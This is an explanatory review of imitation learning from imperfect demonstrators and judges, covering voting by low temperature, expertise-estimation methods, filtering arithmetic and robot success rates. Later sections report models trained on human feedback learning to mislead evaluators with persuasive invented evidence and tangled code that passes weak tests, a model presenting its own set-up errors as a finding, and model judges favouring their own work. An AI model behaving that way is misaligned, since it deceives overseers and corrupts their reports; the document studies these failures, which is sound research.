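Judges take time and make mistakes of their own, and they may be unnecessary when demonstrators make different errors. The correct action may still be the most common one in each situation, in which case a policy that always picks the most common action will avoid the errors. But if demonstrators make the same error, that policy will repeat it every time.

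### An exact copy is only average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study when a model can earn more reward than the best demonstrator it learned from, using imitation alone. They begin by proving that exact copying isn't enough. Suppose k demonstrators face the same situations and supply equal shares of the data. A model that fits the data perfectly gives each action the average of their probabilities:

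π(a | s) = (1/k) Σ πᵢ(a | s),

where πᵢ is the policy of demonstrator i. The model's expected reward is then the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three operators place the cup successfully on 50%, 70% and 90% of attempts, and we count each attempt as a single action, the model succeeds 70% of the time.

A developer can get past this limit after training by lowering the temperature (τ), a language model setting that changes how the model chooses its actions. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the probabilities it learned. Near 0, it almost always takes the most probable action, which amounts to a vote among the demonstrators in which the most popular action wins.

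In the five-step cup task described earlier, 80 of 100 demonstrators acted correctly at each step, and a perfect clone completed the task 33% of the time. With the same data and training, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds of a correct step from 4:1 to 16:1. The clone then gets 94% of steps right and completes 74% of tasks. At 0.25, the odds are 256:1 and it completes 98% of tasks.

### One careless expert or several narrow ones

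The vote also works with a single demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who picks a random action with probability ρ and the best action otherwise. With ten possible actions and ρ = 0.9, the expert picks the best action 19% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time. The best action is still the most common, so a policy that always takes the most common action is right every time. The theory assumes unlimited data, though. With only ten recordings of a situation, a wrong action could easily be the most common by chance.

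They also consider experts with different strengths. Suppose three writers answer multiple-choice questions with four options. One knows law, one medicine and one sport, and each guesses at random outside their own field. On a legal question, the lawyer gives the correct answer and each of the others has a one-in-four chance of giving it. The model learns a probability of 50% for the correct answer and about 17% for each wrong one. If the three fields come up equally often, each writer scores 50% overall, while the vote scores 100%. (On a test that covered only law, it could do no better than match the lawyer.)

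### Chess players rated up to 1000

The experiments in *Transcendence* used real players' errors instead of these tidy random ones. The paper trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from lichess.org, a public site with a collection of about a billion. The networks learned to predict the next characters in the written record of each game, without being given a board, a list of rules or the players' ratings. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish to get a rating. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

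At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they didn't surpass their players, which is what the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass its players at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Over 100 games by the weakest network, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player makes mostly reasonable moves and then a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places. Even at the lower temperature, the network was still far from playing good chess, choosing Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, compared with 23% at a temperature of 1.

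Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. To test this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found the least variation in the data from players rated up to 1500. This supports their explanation, but the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, because positions in the middle of a game rarely repeat. It also counts any difference between players as diversity, including a choice between two equally good moves.

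Since none of the three networks got clearly above 1500, that rating may also be close to the limit for such a small network playing without a board. Zhang and colleagues describe voting as removing errors, and say they have no evidence that it leads to solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

### Who speaks on which subject

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with simulated experts writing about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and filled in the rest with random errors. A small language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

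They also examined what happens when demonstrators don't supply equal shares of the data on every subject. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are always right in their own field and always wrong in the other, but the doctor supplies 90% of the medical answers and the lawyer 90% of the legal ones. An exact copy of the pooled answers is right 90% of the time in both fields, although each person alone scores 50%. No vote is necessary. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of copy can beat both only if

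E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected reward on a question, g is the share of the data on that question that the expert supplies, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, people must tend to supply more of the data where they are better than the others.

In simulations by Abreu and colleagues, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. The researchers present this as a way to overcome misconceptions that non-experts share. But this requires a lot of restraint from non-experts. If one person knows the truth and 99 share the same false belief, each of the 99 has to state that belief less than about 1% as often as the expert states the truth, or the false version will be more common. In robotics there may be no such restraint,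 because an operator demonstrates the whole task, including the parts they do badly.

Abreu and colleagues also found that a model could sometimes combine two facts when no single expert knew both. It answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact, it answered more than 60% correctly.

### When most people share the mistake

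Suppose 60 of 100 operators have learned the same habit of letting go of the cup slightly too early, and the other 40 let go at the right moment. A clone that samples from what it learned makes the mistake 60% of the time, while one that always takes the most common action makes it every time.

| What demonstrators do at this step | Exact copy is right | Most common action is right |
|---|---|---|
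| 80% act correctly | 80% | 100% |
| 40% act correctly, and the rest make six different mistakes equally often | 40% | 100% |
| 40% act correctly, and the rest all make the same mistake | 40% | 0% |

The last two rows have the same share of correct demonstrators, so a developer can't tell from a group's average skill whether voting will help. If letting go early breaks the cup, and demonstrators get each of the other four steps right 80% of the time, an exact copy completes the whole task on about 16% of attempts. The vote gets those four steps right every time but never completes the task, because it always lets go early.

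When each operator is more likely than not to make the same error, collecting more demonstrations makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each operator has a 60% chance of having a bad habit, the majority is wrong 68% of the time with five operators and about 98% of the time with 101. The ice-cream demonstrators shared such a habit, so a policy that always took their most common kind of action would probably move the arm along one axis almost all the time.

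### Popular misconceptions in language models

Language models have shown the same problem with false beliefs. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects including health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering language models, gives the example of asking which company makes the objectively best razor. The truthful answer is that there is no objectively best one, but models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data.

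The best of the models Lin and colleagues tested, which included GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. We would expect this if the false answers came from the training text, since a larger model reproduces that text more accurately. The human score also shows that a misconception can mislead a model even if most people don't hold it. Training on web text in effect weights answers by how often they appear, and an advertising slogan appears far more often than a sentence saying there is no best razor.

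The 58% figure is for models from 2021, before chatbots were common. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions before training with human feedback, and much better afterwards. This fits Lin and colleagues' suggestion that training models for something other than imitation would help more than making them larger.

Later scores are hard to compare with the original ones. *DISCO* reports that the benchmark's creators have removed outdated questions, leaving 791, and now recommend a two-option format, in which guessing scores 50%. The questions have also been public since 2021, so they may be in models' training data. A high score today would therefore be weak evidence that the errors in web text cancel out.

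### Strong models with weak supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model copies the mistakes of a weaker supervisor. They used a small language model to label examples and then fine-tuned a much larger one on those labels. The larger model was usually more accurate than its supervisor, so it had not copied every mistake, but it was less accurate than it would have been with correct labels. Adding a loss term that reinforced the large model's own confident predictions improved results on language tasks. With this term, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

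Zhang and colleagues cite this work as another sign that models can improve on the source of their training data, but the reason is probably different. The chess networks had only the games to learn from, so any improvement had to come from combining the players. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal in pretraining, and the weak labels mainly had to show it which task to do. A strong model's own knowledge can thus correct a supervisor's errors, but only where that knowledge is right, so a misconception found in both the web text and the supervisor's labels goes uncorrected.

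### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

A vote counts everyone equally. A developer who knows which recordings came from which person can try to work out whom to trust, without asking anyone to judge the recordings. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with a method called ILEED. It assumes that each person mixes the best policy with random actions:

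P(a | s, person i) = ρ π(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|.

Here π is the best policy, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρ is person i's expertise in situation s, from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). For continuous actions, such as arm movements, lower expertise spreads the person's actions more widely around the best one. Neither π nor ρ is known in advance, so training searches for the pair that makes the recordings most probable.

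Suppose there are four possible actions, and someone takes one to which the current policy gives a probability of 5%. Behaviour cloning pushes the policy towards that action with full weight. ILEED multiplies the push by the probability that the action came from the policy and not from the random part, which is

ρπ / (ρπ + (1 − ρ)/4).

This value is about 0.64 for a person with an expertise of 0.9 and about 0.02 for a person with an expertise of 0.1. A surprising action therefore still changes the policy when a trusted person takes it, but has almost no effect when an untrusted person does.

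This can work even when good demonstrators are in the minority. In one simulated task, a character had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. One of the ten demonstrators was competent, and the other nine acted almost at random. Behaviour cloning averaged a reward of 0.18 out of a maximum of 1, and ILEED averaged 0.91.

The gains were smaller with six human operators, who used a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. ILEED succeeded in 66.4% of attempts on average over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for a strong form of behaviour cloning. When trained on demonstrations from all six operators, both methods succeeded in 78% of attempts. In a test on chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players in the correct order of skill without seeing their ratings, although its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

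People's errors may be less random than the simulated ones. ILEED treats someone as an expert when a single policy can predict what they do. A person who fumbles at random therefore gets a low score, but one who always lets go of the cup too early is easy to predict. If most operators do the same, ILEED will learn the habit as part of the best policy and give lower scores to the people who let go at the right time. Its guarantees also require every demonstrator to sometimes encounter every situation, which is unlikely when skilled operators avoid the trouble that novices get into.

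### REALM and a wrong majority

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same formula to fine-tuning language models. Annotators choose from a fixed list of labels, for example to mark whether a comment is a personal attack, and REALM learns one reliability score per annotator while fine-tuning the model. It requires a record of who gave each label, and assumes that an unreliable annotator guesses uniformly at random.

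One test used real labels for Wikipedia comments, taken from the 150 crowd workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, REALM was right on 92.4% of test comments and ordinary fine-tuning on 84.7%. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 84.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 84.9% for taking a majority vote before training. Choosing the best and worst workers gave REALM an unusually wide gap in skill to exploit. On a dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made no real difference.

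The most revealing test simulates three annotators on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics. One annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. Each question had a label from only one of them, so about 63% of the labels were wrong. This resembles the case of the 60 operators with the same bad habit, because with two options everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

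| Model size | Ordinary fine-tuning | REALM | Fine-tuning on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million parameters | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| 250 million | 46% | 66% | 68% |
| 780 million | 26% | 76% | 78% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the largest model did much worse than guessing because it had enough capacity to learn the majority's wrong answers. Burns and colleagues found that strong models can improve on a weak supervisor, but the result here shows that a larger model can also copy a wrong majority more thoroughly. The two findings are compatible because a supervisor who is wrong most of the time gives the model much stronger evidence for the wrong answers.

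REALM found the correct answers here even though its formula alone would favour the wrong majority. A model that gave the wrong answers and rated the two bad annotators as reliable would predict two people's labels well, while a model that gave the correct answers would predict only one person's. REALM probably succeeded because the pretrained model already tended to give the correct answers, which made the good annotator look reliable early in training. When REALM adjusted its reliability scores slowly, the middle-sized model learned the errors first and scored only 41%, which supports this explanation.

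In one set of tests, errors by all three annotators leaned towards the same wrong option. REALM still beat ordinary fine-tuning, by 64% to 45% on average for the largest model, but one of the annotators was right 90% of the time. If all the annotators share a false belief and the pretrained model favours the same wrong answers, REALM will rate them all as reliable, because their labels agree with each other and with the model. REALM also can't yet handle written answers such as summaries, because there is no fixed list of options to guess from.

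A few judgements can help when we don't know which demonstrators are right. In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) learn how much weight to give each recorded action by checking the resulting policy against a small set of ranked demonstrations. They note that some earlier methods without such rankings need good demonstrations to outnumber bad ones.

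### Copying what the person meant

ILEED and REALM decide how much to trust an action, but never suggest a different one. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, let the system train on actions near the recorded one, on the assumption that the person may have meant one of those. The designer chooses a radius Δ, and the method treats every action within that distance as a possible intention. For each recorded action, the loss is

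loss = −log Z + H,

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to actions within the radius, and H measures how undecided the policy is among them. The policy pays no penalty for differing from the recorded action as long as it stays within the radius and commits to something.

Suppose operators all mean to release the cup 10 centimetres above the table, but they release it at 8, 9, 11 and 12. With a radius of 2.5 centimetres, a policy that always releases at the same height is within range of all four recordings if that height is between 9.5 and 10.5, which includes the intended 10. With a radius of zero, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning, and the policy has to spread its probability over the four recorded heights.

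To test the method on real mistakes, Sagheb and Losey asked 20 people to use a joystick to make a robot arm hit an air hockey puck. The recordings included misses and off-centre hits. Over 50 trials of each method, with different amounts of training data, their method hit the puck significantly more often than ordinary cloning, a version of ILEED and a method that favours the most common actions. The comparison was unfair to ILEED because the system had no record of who made each recording. In simulations where demonstrators usually acted perfectly but sometimes made a random error, the method that favours common actions occasionally did best, as the theory behind voting would suggest.

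This approach works without identifying the demonstrators, but it assumes that they are all trying to show the same policy and that each intended action lies within the radius of the recorded one. If half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, there may be no single action close enough to both. The approach also can't remove an error that shifts everyone's actions in the same direction. If a misleading camera angle makes all the operators release the cup at heights between 13 and 15 centimetres, any fixed height from 12.5 to 15.5 fits the recordings, and the loss doesn't favour the intended height of 10.

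The radius is also hard to choose. If it is much larger than the demonstrators' errors, the policy becomes too simple and can do worse than ordinary cloning. Sagheb and Losey recommend starting with a small radius and increasing it as long as performance improves, so someone or something has to judge the robot's attempts.

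## Whether people judge better than they demonstrate

If most demonstrators make the same mistake, a policy that follows the majority repeats it. To correct it, a developer needs another source of information, usually a human judge. Judges also make mistakes, including some of the same ones the demonstrators made.

### What a filter does to the error rate

Suppose a developer has 100 demonstrations of placing a cup, and 20 are wrong. If a judge rejects 70% of the wrong demonstrations and 10% of the right ones, that removes 14 wrong and 8 right. Of the 78 that remain, 6 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 7.7%. If the judge instead rejects 10% of each, 90 demonstrations remain and 18 are wrong. The developer has lost a tenth of the data, and the error rate is still 20%.

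In general, if the judge rejects a share w of the wrong recordings and a share r of the right ones,

odds of wrong afterwards = odds of wrong before × (1 − w) / (1 − r).

In the first case the odds go from 1:4 to 1:12. The filter lowers the error rate only if w is larger than r, meaning that the judge rejects a larger share of wrong attempts than of right ones. A judge can fail to do this. In the pen-cap experiments described earlier, the robot learned better from slow demonstrations with small corrections than from fluent ones, so a judge who likes fluency would tend to throw out the useful recordings. If a judge rejects 15% of the right recordings and 5% of the wrong ones, the error rate rises from 20% to about 22%.

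A developer can't tell from a judge's overall accuracy alone whether discarding the recordings that judge rejects will lower the error rate. Suppose 80 of 100 recordings are correct. A judge who approves all of them is right 80 times but leaves the error rate at 20%. If another judge rejects 60% of the wrong recordings and 30% of the correct ones, that judge is right only 68 times, but the error rate among the approved recordings falls to 12.5%.

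It also matters which errors the judge misses. Suppose that 14 of the 20 wrong recordings end with the cup on its side. In the other 6, the operator puts the cup on a shelf meant for plates, and the judge also thinks cups belong there. The judge rejects all 14 fallen cups, none of the 6 misplaced ones, and 10% of the right recordings. The error rate is again 7.7%, but the judge and the demonstrators share all the remaining errors. A second judge who has the same belief and also rejects 10% of the right recordings removes no wrong ones, so the error rate rises to 8.5%. If the second judge had instead caught 70% of the remaining errors, it would have fallen to 2.7%. Extra judges are therefore worth adding when they miss different errors.

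### When judging is easier than doing

The clearest support for relying on judges comes from physically hard tasks, such as carrying the plate of tomatoes with two robot arms, where the operators could name faults they couldn't avoid.

For written answers, the evidence is mostly about time. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark errors in a model's answers to factual questions, or compare several answers. Either task took about six minutes per question, whereas another team had reported that writing one answer to the same kind of question took about 15 minutes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) write that evaluating an answer is typically faster and easier than demonstrating an ideal one, and that training on human feedback takes advantage of this. Meta made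 a similar claim about the annotators for its Llama 2 model. But a quick judgement may still be wrong. The workers in Wu and colleagues' study also had favourable conditions, because they could check each sentence against passages containing the facts.

Judging has less of an advantage when an error comes from something people don't know. A person who doesn't know a library can misuse it when writing code and overlook the same misuse when reading it. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to review short pieces of Python code into which other people had inserted bugs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such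 as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

A judge may also be unable to take in the evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a reading question was correct. They could read the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a language model's argument for the answer it had chosen. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and earned twice as much for a correct decision. They were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Students with Python experience were wrong 31% of the time on programming problems, where they had ten minutes and could run the code.

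The time limit probably accounted for much of the difficulty of the reading questions, since other people had produced the answer key by reading the same passages without one. But more time doesn't help a judge who lacks the relevant evidence. A video can show a cup standing on a shelf without showing how hard the gripper squeezed it, so a judge might approve a grip that would crush a paper cup. Someone judging a summary without the article can assess its style but can't check its dates.

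### Errors in work that judges had approved

OpenAI's study also found hundreds of errors that human judges had missed in real training data. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques of answers, and ran it on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a human annotator had rated "flawless". When the critique pointed to a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

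Neither figure measures the annotators' error rate. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which were presumably worse than average, so the gap between 6% and 24% may come partly from which answers people looked at again and partly from the help they received. Some reviewers may also have accepted a wrong criticism. The 6% could be too low, because two unaided people who miss the same flaw will both call the answer flawless. Agreement between judges, like agreement between demonstrators, is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

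Published research does little to fill the gap. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers from major language-technology conferences in which people evaluated longer pieces of machine-written text, checking each for 20 details that a reader would need to assess or repeat the evaluation. The median paper reported seven. Only 46% reported how often the annotators agreed, about half included the guidelines the annotators followed, and 6% filtered out poor-quality judgements. Papers most often used three annotators, and none calculated in advance how many judgements it needed.

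These figures describe what researchers report. A team may have trained its annotators well and left that out, so the review doesn't measure how often judges are wrong, and readers often can't find out from what is reported.

The project's researchers recently measured their own coders' agreement on a small scale, though. The lead researchers trained three student coders for three weeks with practice papers and individual feedback. On yes-or-no questions about what a paper reported, the students then matched the answer the lead researchers had agreed on 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.51. The test used only five papers, but the questions were about as factual as annotation gets, with the answers on the page, and were more definite than whether a summary is good.

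### Why it is riskier to optimise against a judge

A filter can only choose among attempts that already exist, which limits the harm a bad judge can do. If the judge keeps 78 of 100 demonstrations, no type of error can be more than 100/78, or about 1.3, times as common in the kept set as in the original. More generally, a filter that keeps a share k of the data can multiply the frequency of an error by at most 1/k.

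Now suppose the developer uses the judge to pick the best of many attempts. One summary in a thousand contains an invented statistic that sounds so authoritative that the judge rates it above every honest summary. If the model writes a single summary, the chance of getting one of these is 0.1%. If it writes n summaries and the judge picks the favourite, the chance is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

or about 1% for 10 summaries, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The judge is no worse than before, but a wider search is more likely to include an attempt that the judge wrongly likes.

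Reinforcement learning takes this further, because each time a summary with an invented statistic gets a high score, training makes similar summaries more likely, so they no longer appear only by chance. The loopholes in the Atari experiments are an example. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less accurate once it becomes a target.

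Random judging errors do less damage than consistent ones. If judges pick the better of two summaries 70% of the time and their mistakes are random, the Bradley-Terry formula still gives the better summary the higher score, so the errors mostly slow learning. An error that judges make consistently becomes part of the reward. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and a policy can learn these traits.

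Their main experiment tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes a model better at fooling people. They started with two models trained by imitation, one on example answers and arguments for the reading questions and the other on example programs. They then used reinforcement learning to train each model on a stand-in for human judgement. For the reading questions, this was a reward model, trained in one version on people's judgements of similar arguments and in another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests.

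The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions for each task without knowing which model had produced them.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers judges approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

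Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely increased. The judges were still making an effort. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

The trained model's errors were harder to see. On the reading questions, the imitation model sometimes started out arguing for one answer and ended up arguing for the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. The trained model argued consistently, and the evidence it invented was more persuasive. Its incorrect programs were more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators gave up trying to follow the logic and relied on tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the tests the evaluator had written but only 27% of the full set. The imitation model's program passed 58% of the full set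 but often failed the evaluator's first test.

These numbers also show that training a model for a judge's approval can turn that judge from a useful filter into a harmful one. Suppose half of each model's answers to the reading questions are correct, and the trained model is the version trained on judgements of similar arguments. Judges would approve about 55% of the imitation model's correct answers and 41% of its wrong ones, so keeping only approved answers would lower the share of wrong ones from 50% to about 43%. They would approve about 48% of the trained model's correct answers and 65% of its wrong ones, so the same filter would raise the share of wrong ones to about 58%. This calculation is only rough, because the approval rates in the table come from questions that both models got wrong.

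The experiment used models with about seven billion parameters and gave judges little time. The researchers deliberately made the programming reward as weak as the judges' own checks. Judges with more time or expertise might be harder to fool, though the researchers did not test this. A larger model might also be better at fooling judges.

### Helping the judge

One response is to give judges an assistant that looks for faults. McAleese and colleagues trained a model to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to write critiques that ranked highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors also wrote more comprehensive critiques with the model's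 help than when working alone.

The critic also invented bugs far more often than people did. Contractors working with it reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone, but more than unaided contractors. In the cup example, this kind of help would raise both rejection rates. If they rise from 70% and 10% to 85% and 25%, the error rate after filtering falls from 7.7% to 4.8%, although the filter discards more good data. If they rise to 75% and 30% instead, the error rate increases to 8.2%.

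McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted judgements writes better code. They warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent new biases could make training worse.

Inserting known errors also lets a developer measure the judges' accuracy. If the judges catch 14 of 20 planted errors and reject 8 of 80 attempts known to be good, the developer has an estimate of both rates in the filtering formula. But people can only plant errors they have thought of, so this test is least informative about errors that everyone overlooks.

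Another response is to ask narrower questions. Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark three kinds of error separately: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases; sentences with wrong or unverifiable facts; and answers that left something out. Workers agreed more often on each of these than on which of two answers was better overall, which the researchers attribute to more concrete definitions. The workers still rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended.

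The team trained a separate reward model for each of the three kinds of error and combined the scores. The resulting policy did better on all three than one trained on overall preferences. Narrow questions probably help because a confident tone can't make up for a false date, as it can in an overall rating. They also fit Coyne's advice to judge each dimension by its own standard. But a flaw outside the chosen categories doesn't lower the policy's score, and a judge who can't tell whether a fact is true won't do better when asked about facts separately. Wen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed feedback would make judges harder to mislead.

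Developers can rely less on judges when they can check the outcome. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. For programming, this meant passing every test for a problem, an average of 34, instead of only the two simplest. Both rewards checked outcomes, and the model exploited the weaker one. A check can miss failures it doesn't cover, like the camera in the earlier example that counts a cup as placed when the gripper is still holding it. Many tasks also have no affordable check. Wen and colleagues say that establishing true correctness usually takes experts without a time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale, and the quality of a summary can't be established with a set of tests like those used for programming.

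Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading answers from a model's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models, which had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training.

### Models as judges

Since human judges are slow and fallible, many researchers now use language models to judge other models' work. About half the papers that Mei and colleagues read did so, and a fifth of those used a model to judge some qualities that no person checked.

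Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees.

In an earlier round of the same tests, a model misjudged its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a person had to notice that the set-up had caused them.

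Models can also favour their own work. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability doesn't reduce this preference and can increase it. Some of the preference could be justified, since a model's own answer may be the best one, but *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models still favoured their own judgements, and those of related models, after the researchers had accounted for quality. It also suggests that a model may simply rate familiar text highly, or may write in a certain style because it rates that style highly. In the second case, a judge from another company could have the same bias if it had learned to rate the same style highly. A model that favours its own work could reject good human demonstrations more often than its own worse attempts, in which case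 w is smaller than r and filtering makes the data worse.

People also overrate their own work. The contractors in OpenAI's study usually rated their own critiques higher than other people rated them, so the researchers didn't let contractors rate their own critiques in the evaluation. A developer can apply the same rule to models by having an unrelated model judge a model's answers. People can also check a sample of the judge's decisions against human work of known quality.

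## What flawed demonstrations do to robots trained by copying

Having judges look for demonstrators' errors takes time and money, so a developer first needs to know how much harm those errors do. The clearest measurements come from robotics, where researchers can train the same kind of policy on different people's demonstrations and count how often the robot succeeds.

### Six operators and two tasks

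In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) released robomimic, a public collection of demonstrations and training code. For one part of it, six people each recorded 50 demonstrations per task by steering simulated robot arms. The researchers classed two of these operators as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse", based on their experience. In the Can task, the arm moves a drinks can from a large bin into a smaller one. In the Square task, it fits a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision.

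The table gives success rates for policies trained on 100 demonstrations from each pair of operators, and on all 200 together. Each figure is the best rate among the versions saved during training, averaged over three training runs. A policy with memory receives recent observations as well as the current one.

| Task and policy | Better operators | Worse operators | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, with memory | 66.0% | 39.3% | 73.3% |
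| Square, without memory | 58.7% | 22.0% | 46.7% |
| Can, with memory | 99.3% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Can, without memory | 83.3% | 56.7% | 76.0% |

The demonstrators' skill clearly affected how well the policies performed, and poor data hurt the policy without memory most. Adding the worse operators' recordings to the better ones lowered that policy's success rate but raised the success rate of the policy with memory, perhaps partly because memory lets a policy identify whose style of movement it is following and continue in it. Even so, 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator gave a success rate of 84% on Square, compared with 73% for the 200 from mixed operators.

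### How many worse demonstrations equal a better one

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (November 2026), Guo, Ren and colleagues re-examined the recordings from the better and worse operators. They trained nearly 1,000 policies with memory, each on 10 to 100 demonstrations. They compared groups using the data multiple, the number of demonstrations from one group needed to replace each demonstration from another and reach the same success rate.

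To compute it, they take the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of successes divided by failures, and fit a line for each group:

ln(successes / failures) = c + β ln N.

N is the number of demonstrations, c differs between the groups, and both groups share the slope β. Setting the two log-odds equal and solving for the ratio of the two values of N gives the multiple:

k = exp((c for better − c for worse) / β).

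On a graph, ln k is the horizontal distance between the two lines. In one training run on Square, that distance was 0.73, so k was about 2.07 and each worse demonstration was worth 0.48 of a better one. Over 24 runs, k averaged 1.55 (95% interval 1.39 to 1.73), so about 62 demonstrations from the worse operators were worth 40 from the better ones.

The shared slope is a simplification, because the lines for sets containing worse demonstrations were somewhat flatter. This suggests the multiple grows by about 31% between 12 and 100 demonstrations.

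Robomimic counts a trial as a failure if the robot takes longer than 25 seconds. Guo and colleagues let each trial run for up to 200 seconds and recorded when it succeeded, so they could score the same policies under different time limits.

| Time limit | Multiple on Square | Multiple on Can |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.58 |

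On Square, most of the gap comes from slowness. Demonstrations from worse operators last 1.93 times as long on average as those from better operators, and the policies trained on them are slower too. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations from the worse operators succeeded in 35% of trials within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, while those trained on the better operators improved only from 55% to 57%. By 200 seconds, the interval for the multiple includes 1, so the two groups of operators may be equally good at teaching the robot to finish the task eventually.

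Removing the moments when the arm was nearly still reduces the ratio of lengths only to 1.81, so these operators seem to have moved slowly throughout. The two worse operators paused for 5% and 11% of the time in their demonstrations, while policies trained on 100 of those demonstrations paused for 22%. Some of that difference comes from failed trials, in which a robot can sit stuck until the time limit.

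Slowness still matters when the goal is to put many nuts on rods. With a 100-second limit, the policies trained on worse operators' demonstrations achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of running time.

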